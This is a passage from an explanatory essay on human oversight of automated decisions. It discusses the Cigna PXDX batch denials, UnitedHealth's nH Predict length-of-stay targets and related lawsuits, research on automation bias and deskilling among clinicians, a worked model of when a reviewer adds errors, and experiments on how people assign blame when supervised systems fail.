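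In involved interaction, the driver first types that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling, then when she needs to be there, what she has to bring and whether anyone is coming with her. It does some computing after each answer, and an early answer can determine which questions come later. At the end it may suggest a route, the train because the traffic is bad, or another day closer to the sibling's birthday. The driver has influenced what kind of answer she gets as well as which road she takes.

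A planner can ask a driver many questions without giving them this much influence. If it always asks the same twenty yes-or-no questions, a developer could get the same results by displaying every combination of answers at the end and letting the driver pick one. The two designs differ little computationally, but they differ greatly for the driver, who would have to choose from 1,048,576 combinations in the second. Chiodo and colleagues accept that people "do not operate like abstract oracles" and that a designer has to consider human limits separately.

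The line between stopping a system and choosing its result is also less clear in an office than in a car. If the housing clerk refuses to confirm a rejection, what happens next depends on the office's rules. The file might go back into the queue and the software might reject it again the next morning, in which case she has only caused a delay. If her refusal means that the man gets his rent support, she has decided the outcome. An applicant who reads that staff may decline any recommendation does not know which rule applies.

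Even an expert would find some systems hard to classify. To show that a reviewer does more than trivial monitoring, an assessor has to rule out that the machine would produce the same results without the reviewer, and a few examples cannot do that. A developer could also pad the process with questions the machine can already answer, such as "What is 1+1?", an example from Chiodo and colleagues. Worse, the software could collect a considered judgment from the reviewer and then ignore it or do the opposite of what the reviewer decided.

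They recommend involved interaction where possible, because it gives the person more chances to spot a problem before the system produces a result, and because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. This argument is theoretical, and they did not test the three arrangements against each other. They also acknowledge that long exchanges tire people, and that many small questions may change the output very little. Trivial monitoring can also be useful, and may even be the most important job in the building if the person can stop a dangerous machine and is warned in time.

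### Why more involvement makes responsibility harder to assign

Greater involvement also makes it harder to assign responsibility after something goes wrong. Investigators can easily see what a person contributed if that person only decided to use a system and then accepted its result. But if the person gave thirty answers, each in response to what the machine had done with the one before, investigators may have a complete record and still not know which answer led to the harm. The extra questions do make it clearer how the system reached its result, so Chiodo and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and responsibility.

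They argue for the trade-off informally, without proving it, but the route planner suggests why it is hard to escape. Suppose the driver answers the planner's questions and it sends her down a road that floods. An investigator could run the planner again with a different answer to its fourth question. The planner might then ask a fifth question that the driver never saw, and the investigator would have to guess her answer. The investigator would not have to guess if she had picked one of four routes from a screen.

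Blame is easiest to assign to people whose part was small. A clerk who clicks "confirm" leaves a record with her name and the time on it, and people can easily mistake that record for evidence that she controlled the decision. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where AI scanners picked out visitors for staff to search by hand. The early explanation was "human error" in the manual search. Chiodo and colleagues class the searches as endpoint action and point out that the scanners may have had a high rate of false alarms. They attribute the failure to poor integration between the scanners and the staff.

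One of the paper's authors heard similar reasoning while advising more than 25 AI start-ups on ethics between 2020 and 2022. Several times, developers said that a given problem would be human error, so their company would not be responsible for it. Some developers thus thought, before any accident had happened, that their own responsibility ended with the user. These are informal recollections from a single accelerator programme, so they do not show how common the attitude is.

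Chiodo and colleagues do not want companies to keep human roles simple just to make blame clear. They suggest that when nobody can trace the cause of a failure, courts look to British rulings on mesothelioma, a cancer that workers developed after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. The judges made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure, even though no one could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. A court could similarly divide liability for an AI system's failure rather than place it all on the person who gave the last answer.

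The three arrangements describe what a person can choose. They leave out how much time the person has, what they know and what happens to them if they disagree. Chiodo and colleagues list problems with these separately, as ways oversight fails. In their reading of the SCHUFA case, the credit score came with a weak form of endpoint action but reverted to trivial monitoring in practice. A role can therefore formally include a real query and still have almost no effect.

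### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

Insurance rules in many American states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed rejections without opening the patients' files. Under a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, a computer compared claims with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses, and turned down payment if the treatment did not match the diagnosis. Cigna's medical directors then signed the rejections electronically in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to sign 50 at a time.

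According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The housing clerk spends 72 seconds on each application, sixty times the Cigna average. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

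According to former employees, the doctors did not see patients' medical records, which nobody could read in 1.2 seconds. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who developed the system with his team at Cigna, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX claims at all. He defended the practice, saying that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that checking each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle".

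If the list is correct, Muney has a point, because a doctor adds little to a comparison between two codes. But Cigna presented its denials to patients as medical judgments. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his own physician had suspected. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill in a letter, signed by one of its medical directors, that said the test was not "medically necessary". A patient who receives such a letter will reasonably assume that a doctor has considered whether he needed the test.

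Van Terheyden appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier vitamin D deficiency, though it is hard to see how he could have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Time alone does not make a review effective, since the second Cigna doctor referred to his records and still reached a conclusion that the outside doctor rejected.

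Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. When the reporters asked whether PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna said this description was "incorrect", but it declined to elaborate and did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reported that the company also complained publicly of factual errors. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported that Cigna argued in court that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how the process works and when the company uses it.

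PXDX is a very simple system. Cigna adopted it more than a decade before the report, and in its answer to one lawsuit Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". But a doctor who signs fifty rejections in ten seconds would have no more influence over them if they came from an advanced AI model instead of a list.

### Making agreement the cheaper option

The reviews were fast because of a decision about costs. Before PXDX, rejecting a claim on medical grounds usually required screening by a nurse and review by a medical director, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars. Many routine tests cost no more than that, so Cigna paid for them. Batch signing made rejection cheap, while a proper review remained as expensive as before. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PXDX cases. As ProPublica describes the scorecard,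 it did not record whether a director had slowed down to look into one of the fifty claims on the screen.

A corporate presentation from 2014 shows how this worked for one procedure, a test for nerve damage. Cigna was then paying for every such test without review. According to the presentation's estimates, adding the test to the PXDX list would lead to more than 17,800 rejections a year and save roughly $2.4 million, but would also create "a negative customer experience". Cigna added it. The estimated saving was about $135 per rejected claim, so if an individual review really cost a few hundred dollars, reviewing each of these claims properly would have cost more than rejecting them saved.

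The presentation also weakens Cigna's explanation that it designed PXDX to speed up payments. Faster payment cannot be the reason Cigna added the nerve test, since it was already paying for all of those tests. The explanation may be true of some screenings, and ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved.

Patients could still appeal, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would. The work of checking whether a rejection was medically sound moved from the company's doctors to patients like van Terheyden, most of whom have no medical training. Former employees said Cigna knew many patients would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than fight it.

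Unlike Elish's account of Three Mile Island, this case includes some evidence of what the organisation knew. It comes from only one person, an anonymous former official who helped to conceive the programme. The official said that executives thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone" and sent it to the company's lawyers, who approved it. People at Cigna had therefore considered whether such quick signatures were enough. If the lawyers sincerely believed they were, the company was relying on a generous reading of the rules, and it would be harder to accuse it of deliberate pretence.

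Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), they said they were challenging the mass denial of claims "without meaningful medical review". In March 2025, a judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Courthouse News reported that, according to Cigna, PXDX had not evaluated those plaintiffs' insurance claims. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and they and Cigna were asking for more time to prepare (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

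### A target for matching the forecast

An employer can give reviewers enough time and still discourage them from disagreeing. UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages the care of members who need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long each patient will stay by comparing them with a database of six million earlier patients.

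In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman, of the health news outlet STAT, reported that naviHealth had turned the estimate into a target for its staff. (The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces their articles.) According to internal documents, the company expected case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the length nH Predict had forecast. In 2023 it reduced the margin to less than 1%. The margin applied to the combined stays of all a manager's patients, so if the forecasts for ten patients added up to 100 days, their actual stays could total no more than 101.

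This leaves little room to disagree about one patient. A case manager whom Ross and Herman observed had 27 patients. If each had a forecast of 17 days, the total would be 459 days and the margin about four and a half days. A manager who correctly allowed one patient another week of intravenous antibiotics would miss the target, unless other patients went home early.

Former employees said that missing the length-of-stay target had consequences. Managers questioned whether people who repeatedly asked for longer stays needed retraining, and when patients appealed against a refusal, supervisors wanted to know what had gone wrong. A training document told case managers how to reply when a nursing home objected that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to explain that the forecast was based on similar patients across the country and, if necessary, ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"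 Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals that included the target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her workload, so her case does not show whether missing the target alone would have led to her dismissal.

UnitedHealth told STAT that it was "false" to say naviHealth used the tool, or encouraged employees to use it, to deny care. A spokesperson acknowledged the 1% target but said that it was one of several performance measures, that supervisors looked into why someone missed it, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients or judge anyone on it alone. Former employees say the target mattered more than that. STAT's November 2023 article relies on three of them, two of them anonymous, and on the documents. It is good evidence that the company set the target, but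 weaker evidence of how strictly managers across the country enforced it.

Some of the former employees found nH Predict useful for understanding what patients were likely to need, and one supported it because it helped people get home sooner, where most of them wanted to be. They complained that managers stopped treating the forecast as a guide after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. The forecast's accuracy therefore matters less here than whether staff were free to depart from it.

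### Separating the person who knows from the person who decides

UnitedHealth's main defence is that care coordinators do not deny care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes how about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors divide the work. The coordinators are nurses, physiotherapists and other health professionals who deal directly with patients and nursing homes. They may approve a longer stay but may not refuse one. If a coordinator can't tell whether the stay is medically necessary, a medical director, who is a licensed physician, reviews the patient's information and decides. UnitedHealth says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict, which it says helps staff plan discharges and choose dates for reviewing cases.

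On paper, requiring two people to refuse care but only one to approve it protects patients well, because refusal takes more work. At Cigna, however, the extra work was in examining a case closely.

Ross and Herman's sources describe a different process. In 2021 several employees complained in internal messages that medical directors had cut off patients whom the employees had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. When they asked about one physician reviewer who repeatedly overruled them, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If that was true, someone who did not know the patients was overruling the employees who did. Coordinators would then have been asked for recommendations that nobody used.

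A senior manager at naviHealth said the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its physicians to read every document in a case. UnitedHealth said in a court filing that this training lasts eight to twelve weeks. It did not say how many cases each physician decides in a day, which would help show whether they have time to read every document. There is one physician for about sixteen coordinators, so the physicians' workload could be light if coordinators approve most stays themselves, and very heavy if they refer most patients.

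The two accounts also conflict on what coordinators may do. UnitedHealth says they can approve further care, but Lynch and other former case managers said most of their requests for extensions failed. The company may have changed its procedures between 2023 and 2026, or the target may have discouraged coordinators from using a power they always had.

An older case bears on the claim that physicians do not rely on the tool. In 2019, naviHealth's algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress herself or go to the toilet without help. Records obtained by STAT show that two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. More than a year later,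 a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars. The case shows that a medical director could make the final decision, as the process required, and still rely on the forecast. It cannot show how UnitedHealth's reviewers behave now, because Walter had a different insurer and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth.

The division of labour also left Lynch to face the families. She said that some relatives screamed at her and that she got used to explaining that she was only a messenger, because a physician made the final decision. She was the person patients saw, but by her account she could neither grant the extra days nor explain convincingly why they had been refused.

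### What UnitedHealth promised its members

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two claims based on the members' contracts go ahead. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions about care, so the court has to consider whether the company kept that promise. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced a similar question about Uber's reviewers.

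In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017. The plaintiffs can use these to compare working practices before and after the company began using nH Predict. UnitedHealth had wanted to limit the evidence to the period in which it used the tool, and the performance records to medical directors. It must also produce documents from its internal AI Review Board about the oversight of nH Predict, and documents on whether developers designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. It does not have to produce the source code or data.

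The judge also cited a Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so the rate alone does not show which of them caused the increase. The order decides only what evidence the plaintiffs may see. It leaves for later in the case whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

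In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the allegations and pointed out that the court had not certified the case as a class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

### When reviewers rarely disagree

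Neither ProPublica nor STAT reports how often the reviewers at these companies disagreed with the software. ProPublica counts rejections, but not how often a Cigna doctor declined to sign one. STAT describes targets and the experiences of staff and patients, but gives no overall rate at which medical directors approved stays longer than the forecast. According to Ross and Herman, insurers and outside adjudicators eventually overturn most appealed denials of skilled nursing care under Medicare Advantage, but people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't.

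Even a very low override rate would not prove that a reviewer had failed to check the recommendations. If the housing software makes 20 mistakes in 400 recommendations, a clerk who corrects only those 20 has an override rate of 5%. If the software improves and makes only two mistakes in 400, the same clerk's rate falls to 0.5%, close to the 0% of a colleague who confirms everything without reading it. To tell the two clerks apart, someone has to find out how many mistakes the software made.

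naviHealth's target makes its figures even harder to interpret. Once managers judge staff on how closely patients' stays match the forecasts, a close match could mean either that the forecasts are good or that staff sent people home on the forecast day whether or not they were ready. The length of the stays is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The evaluation and disciplinary records that UnitedHealth must now hand over might make this clear, if they show what happened to employees who thought a patient should stay longer.

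## Why human overseers miss errors

A reviewer with enough time, the right information and the authority to say no can still confirm a wrong recommendation. Psychologists attribute many such mistakes to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, people make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. The housing clerk makes an error of commission if she confirms a rejection although the payslip on her screen shows a lower income than the software recorded. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged payslip because the software raised no alert.

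Conscientious people miss errors too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users may overlook signs of a mistake or regard the system's judgment as better than their own, and a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this bias. Trusting the system's judgment over one's own is often reasonable, which makes the habit hard to train away.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

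In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues report an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, after seeing suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, that share fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

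Losses in hospitals should be smaller than this. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical studies, points out that the AI system was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the answers, and that the error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The figures do not include unaided reading, so some of the gap may also come from the help of correct suggestions. Still, the experiment shows that many experts follow bad advice in their own field.

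AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study of errors of omission in which Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tracked readers' eyes. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI, according to Sánchez. They also gave those cases less visual attention, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports. The readers could find most of these cancers unaided, so they did not lack the skill. But the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

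Experience sometimes protects people better than it did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

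Teaching people about AI may not be enough to stop them from missing its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received language model advice that was deliberately wrong in half of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians believed it came from a human expert, so part of automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice.

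### Anchoring and rare errors

People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own, an effect called *anchoring*. If the clerk sees "reject" first, she may read the rest of the file looking for reasons to reject. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts anchoring among the obstacles to oversight.

People also struggle to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School notes that readers of medical images miss a larger share of cancers as the disease becomes rarer (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). If the same is true of mistakes in software, a developer who halves the error rate also makes the reviewer more likely to miss each remaining mistake.

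*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students. Those who had repeatedly come across court cases invented by an AI scored 4.2 out of 5 for how often they checked its citations by hand, while those who had never seen one scored 2.8. But students who check more will also find more invented cases, so the survey does not show whether seeing them leads students to check more.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

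In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave the operator the rest, including the task of taking over when the machine fails. As the machine improves, operators practise less and know less about what it is doing at any moment, so they are less prepared to take over.

*Situation awareness* is knowing what is going on around you and what it means. Operators tend to lose it when they switch from doing a task to watching a machine do it. The pilots of flight 447 had only minutes to regain it after the handoff. Mitchell and colleagues see the same problem among programmers who supervise AI agents. These programmers may approve one step after another without paying close attention.

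Skill fades more slowly. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. In the three months before the tool was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies, compared with 22.4% of the 648 they performed without the tool in the three months after.

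The doctors may have come to rely on the tool, but the study was observational, so other explanations are possible. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies in the first phase and 27.2% in the last, not a significant change. The less experienced doctors did not get significantly better or worse either.

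Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. Recovery after stopping would not help much with oversight, because people who check an AI system's output every day are still using AI, as the Polish doctors were.

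### Where human-AI pairs lose and gain

The review *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which Wilson and colleagues cite, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. People with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

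The second figure was −0.27 for decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, as overseers do when they review recommendations. For tasks in which participants created something, such as a text or an image, it was 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

The result also depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One team's experiments show both patterns. The AI was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule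 the AI, though they did not test this.

An organisation may tell the public both that its system outperforms its staff and that its staff check the system. These statements can both be true, but human involvement reduced performance on average when the system outperformed people.

Newer AI systems have not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The human checks on the agents' work were also small. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74%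 for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

### Checking a language model without feedback

Reviewers can learn when to distrust a system if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments to test how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

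When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow a chatbot with a perfect record more often than one that had always been wrong (67% against 21%). Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The researchers had chosen questions that people find hard, and a pilot group got only 47% right, so participants had little knowledge to check the chatbot's arguments against, and a specialist might have noticed more.

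The housing clerk works without such feedback. After she confirms a rejection, she never learns that the software misread the applicant's income unless he appeals. She may therefore work for years and learn very little about when to distrust the software.

Transcripts of everyday chatbot use suggest that people question only a minority of the answers they could question. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 replies to such answers. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. Almost a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. Transcripts do not show checks that people make elsewhere. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed said that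 they check output, for example by comparing it with other online sources.

### How a careful reviewer can add mistakes

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the housing software has improved and now makes eight mistakes in 400 recommendations a day, an error rate of 2%. The clerk's *catch rate*, the share of the software's mistakes that she detects, is 50%, so she corrects four. She also wrongly rejects 5% of the 392 correct recommendations, or about 20, so only four of her roughly 24 overrides fix a mistake. Because she misses four mistakes and adds about 20, her review raises the number of wrong decisions from eight to about 24.

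A catch rate of 50% is not especially pessimistic, since *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 203 scientific peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. A manager could even find the clerk's 6% override rate reassuring, because it shows that the clerk does not confirm everything.

The table shows how many of the 400 decisions are wrong by the end of the day as the error rate and her catch rate vary, assuming she still rejects 5% of the correct recommendations.

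| Software's error rate | Wrong without review | Wrong after review, 25% catch rate | Wrong after review, 50% catch rate | Wrong after review, 90% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| 10% | 40 | 48 | 38 | 22 |
| 20% | 80 | 76 | 56 | 24 |

If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly rejects, her review reduces mistakes only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. If she catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct recommendations, the software has to be wrong more than about 9% of the time for her review to help. At an error rate of 2%, even catching every error would not be enough, because she would add about 20 mistakes for every eight she fixed. To break even at that error rate while catching 50% of errors, she could wrongly reject no more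 than about 1% of correct recommendations.

The office could make better use of the same clerk by treating each override as a request for a second look. Errors would no longer be rare for a colleague who examined only those 24 files, since one in six would contain a real mistake, instead of one in 50. If the colleague judged all 24 correctly, the office would end the day with four mistakes instead of eight.

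### What makes review work better

Some of the strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 women. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual two readings, while their reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no worse. However, the trial didn't test the AI alone, so it shows that the AI helped the radiologists but not how well they corrected its mistakes.

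A cardiology trial comes closer to testing oversight. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up statements, in 6.5% of a language model's responses. The cardiologists who supervised the model identified most of its hallucinations, and working with it led to fewer errors overall. They often described the hallucinations as mild, and the model corrected itself when they asked about one.

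Review seems to work better when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when they make the output easy to verify. The housing software could show the figure it used for the man's income beside the payslip line it came from. The clerk could then spot that mistake in a few seconds.

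Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a study by Pesapane and colleagues, who suggest that radiologists read each image unaided and record their impression first. This takes time, because the reviewer does the whole job before consulting the AI. Even with ordinary checking, AI may save little labour. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot trial with 17 physicians in Kyoto. Those who corrected a language model's drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster than those who wrote from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. An organisation that bought AI to save labour therefore has a reason to avoid more careful review.

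People and AI could also handle different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided the work this way, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and giving them ways to keep up their skills.

### When "the operator should have noticed" is a weak defence

It is fairer to ask what other people with an operator's training would have done with the same display and workload than to judge her in hindsight. Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were wrong more often than not when the suggestion they were shown was wrong. If a hospital disciplined one of them for following such a suggestion, it would be punishing her for an error most of her colleagues would also have made. Researchers have studied automation bias for decades, so an organisation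 that designs such a task can predict that some errors will get through, and it cannot answer every complaint by saying that the operator should have noticed.

The case for blaming the operator is stronger if she had plenty of time and an easy way to check, and if her colleagues usually caught the same kind of mistake. It is stronger still if she never opened the file. Some personal responsibility may also improve her work. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch said that people who feel accountable for their own decisions may show less automation bias. An employer could hold the operator responsible for following a workable checking procedure without holding her responsible for every mistake the procedure fails to catch.

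When an overseer misses an error, the developer and the deployer may blame each other. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems will have to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this duty falls on developers alone, although deployers control some of the causes, such as working conditions. Deployers have to choose competent overseers, but even a competent overseer will miss mistakes when reviewing 400 files a day.

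Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case, partly because it may be impossible to establish what the unbiased decision would have been. A court cannot tell from one click on "confirm" whether the clerk was careless or made a mistake that most people would have made. It would need to know how often other reviewers miss similar errors, which the deployer could measure by planting known mistakes among their files. A deployer that has never measured this has little basis for saying its clerk should have done better.

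## Whom people blame when a supervised system fails

Newspaper readers and jurors usually don't know how often other reviewers would have missed the mistake that the housing clerk missed. Elish argued that people tend to blame the nearest human in such cases. Researchers have since tested this idea by asking participants to read *vignettes*, short descriptions of invented incidents, and then rate or divide the blame.

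Researchers can test whether people blame the human more than the machine, or whether they blame the machine and its maker less because a human was there. The second question matters more to an organisation that advertises human oversight, but few experiments test it directly.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) reports the best-known experiments on whom people blame when a supervised system fails. Awad, Levine and six colleagues described cars with a main driver and a backup driver, who was meant to step in if the main driver made an error. Either driver could be a person or a machine. A machine with a human backup resembles Tesla's Autopilot, in which the car does most of the driving and the person must watch. In the most important scenarios, the main driver failed to swerve around a pedestrian,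 the backup driver failed to correct the error, and the pedestrian died.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each party was and how far it had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. In Study 2, which had 779 American participants, some rated the car and others rated the company that designed it. Car and company together scored 75.6 when the car was fully automated. They scored 59.5 when a human was the backup, although the machine had made the same mistake. When the human was the main driver and the machine the backup, they scored 48.5. (The two versions with a human had 382 participants between them.)

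Spreading the blame over more drivers doesn't explain the whole reduction, since it also mattered whether the second driver was human. Study 1, with 786 participants, included a car in which both drivers were machines. A machine in that car scored 68, compared with 57.2 for a main machine with a human backup and 53.4 for a machine that was backup to a human. Participants may, however, have seen the two machines as one product, so that blaming one did nothing to excuse the other.

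When a human and a machine shared a car and both erred, people rated the human about 17 points higher on blame in each of the first two studies. The gap was smaller in the other three. It was 3.6 points in Study 3, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. It was 10.7 points in Study 4, where 375 online workers read about the crash in a realistic news report, and 2.6 points in Study 5, where 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population read the same reports.

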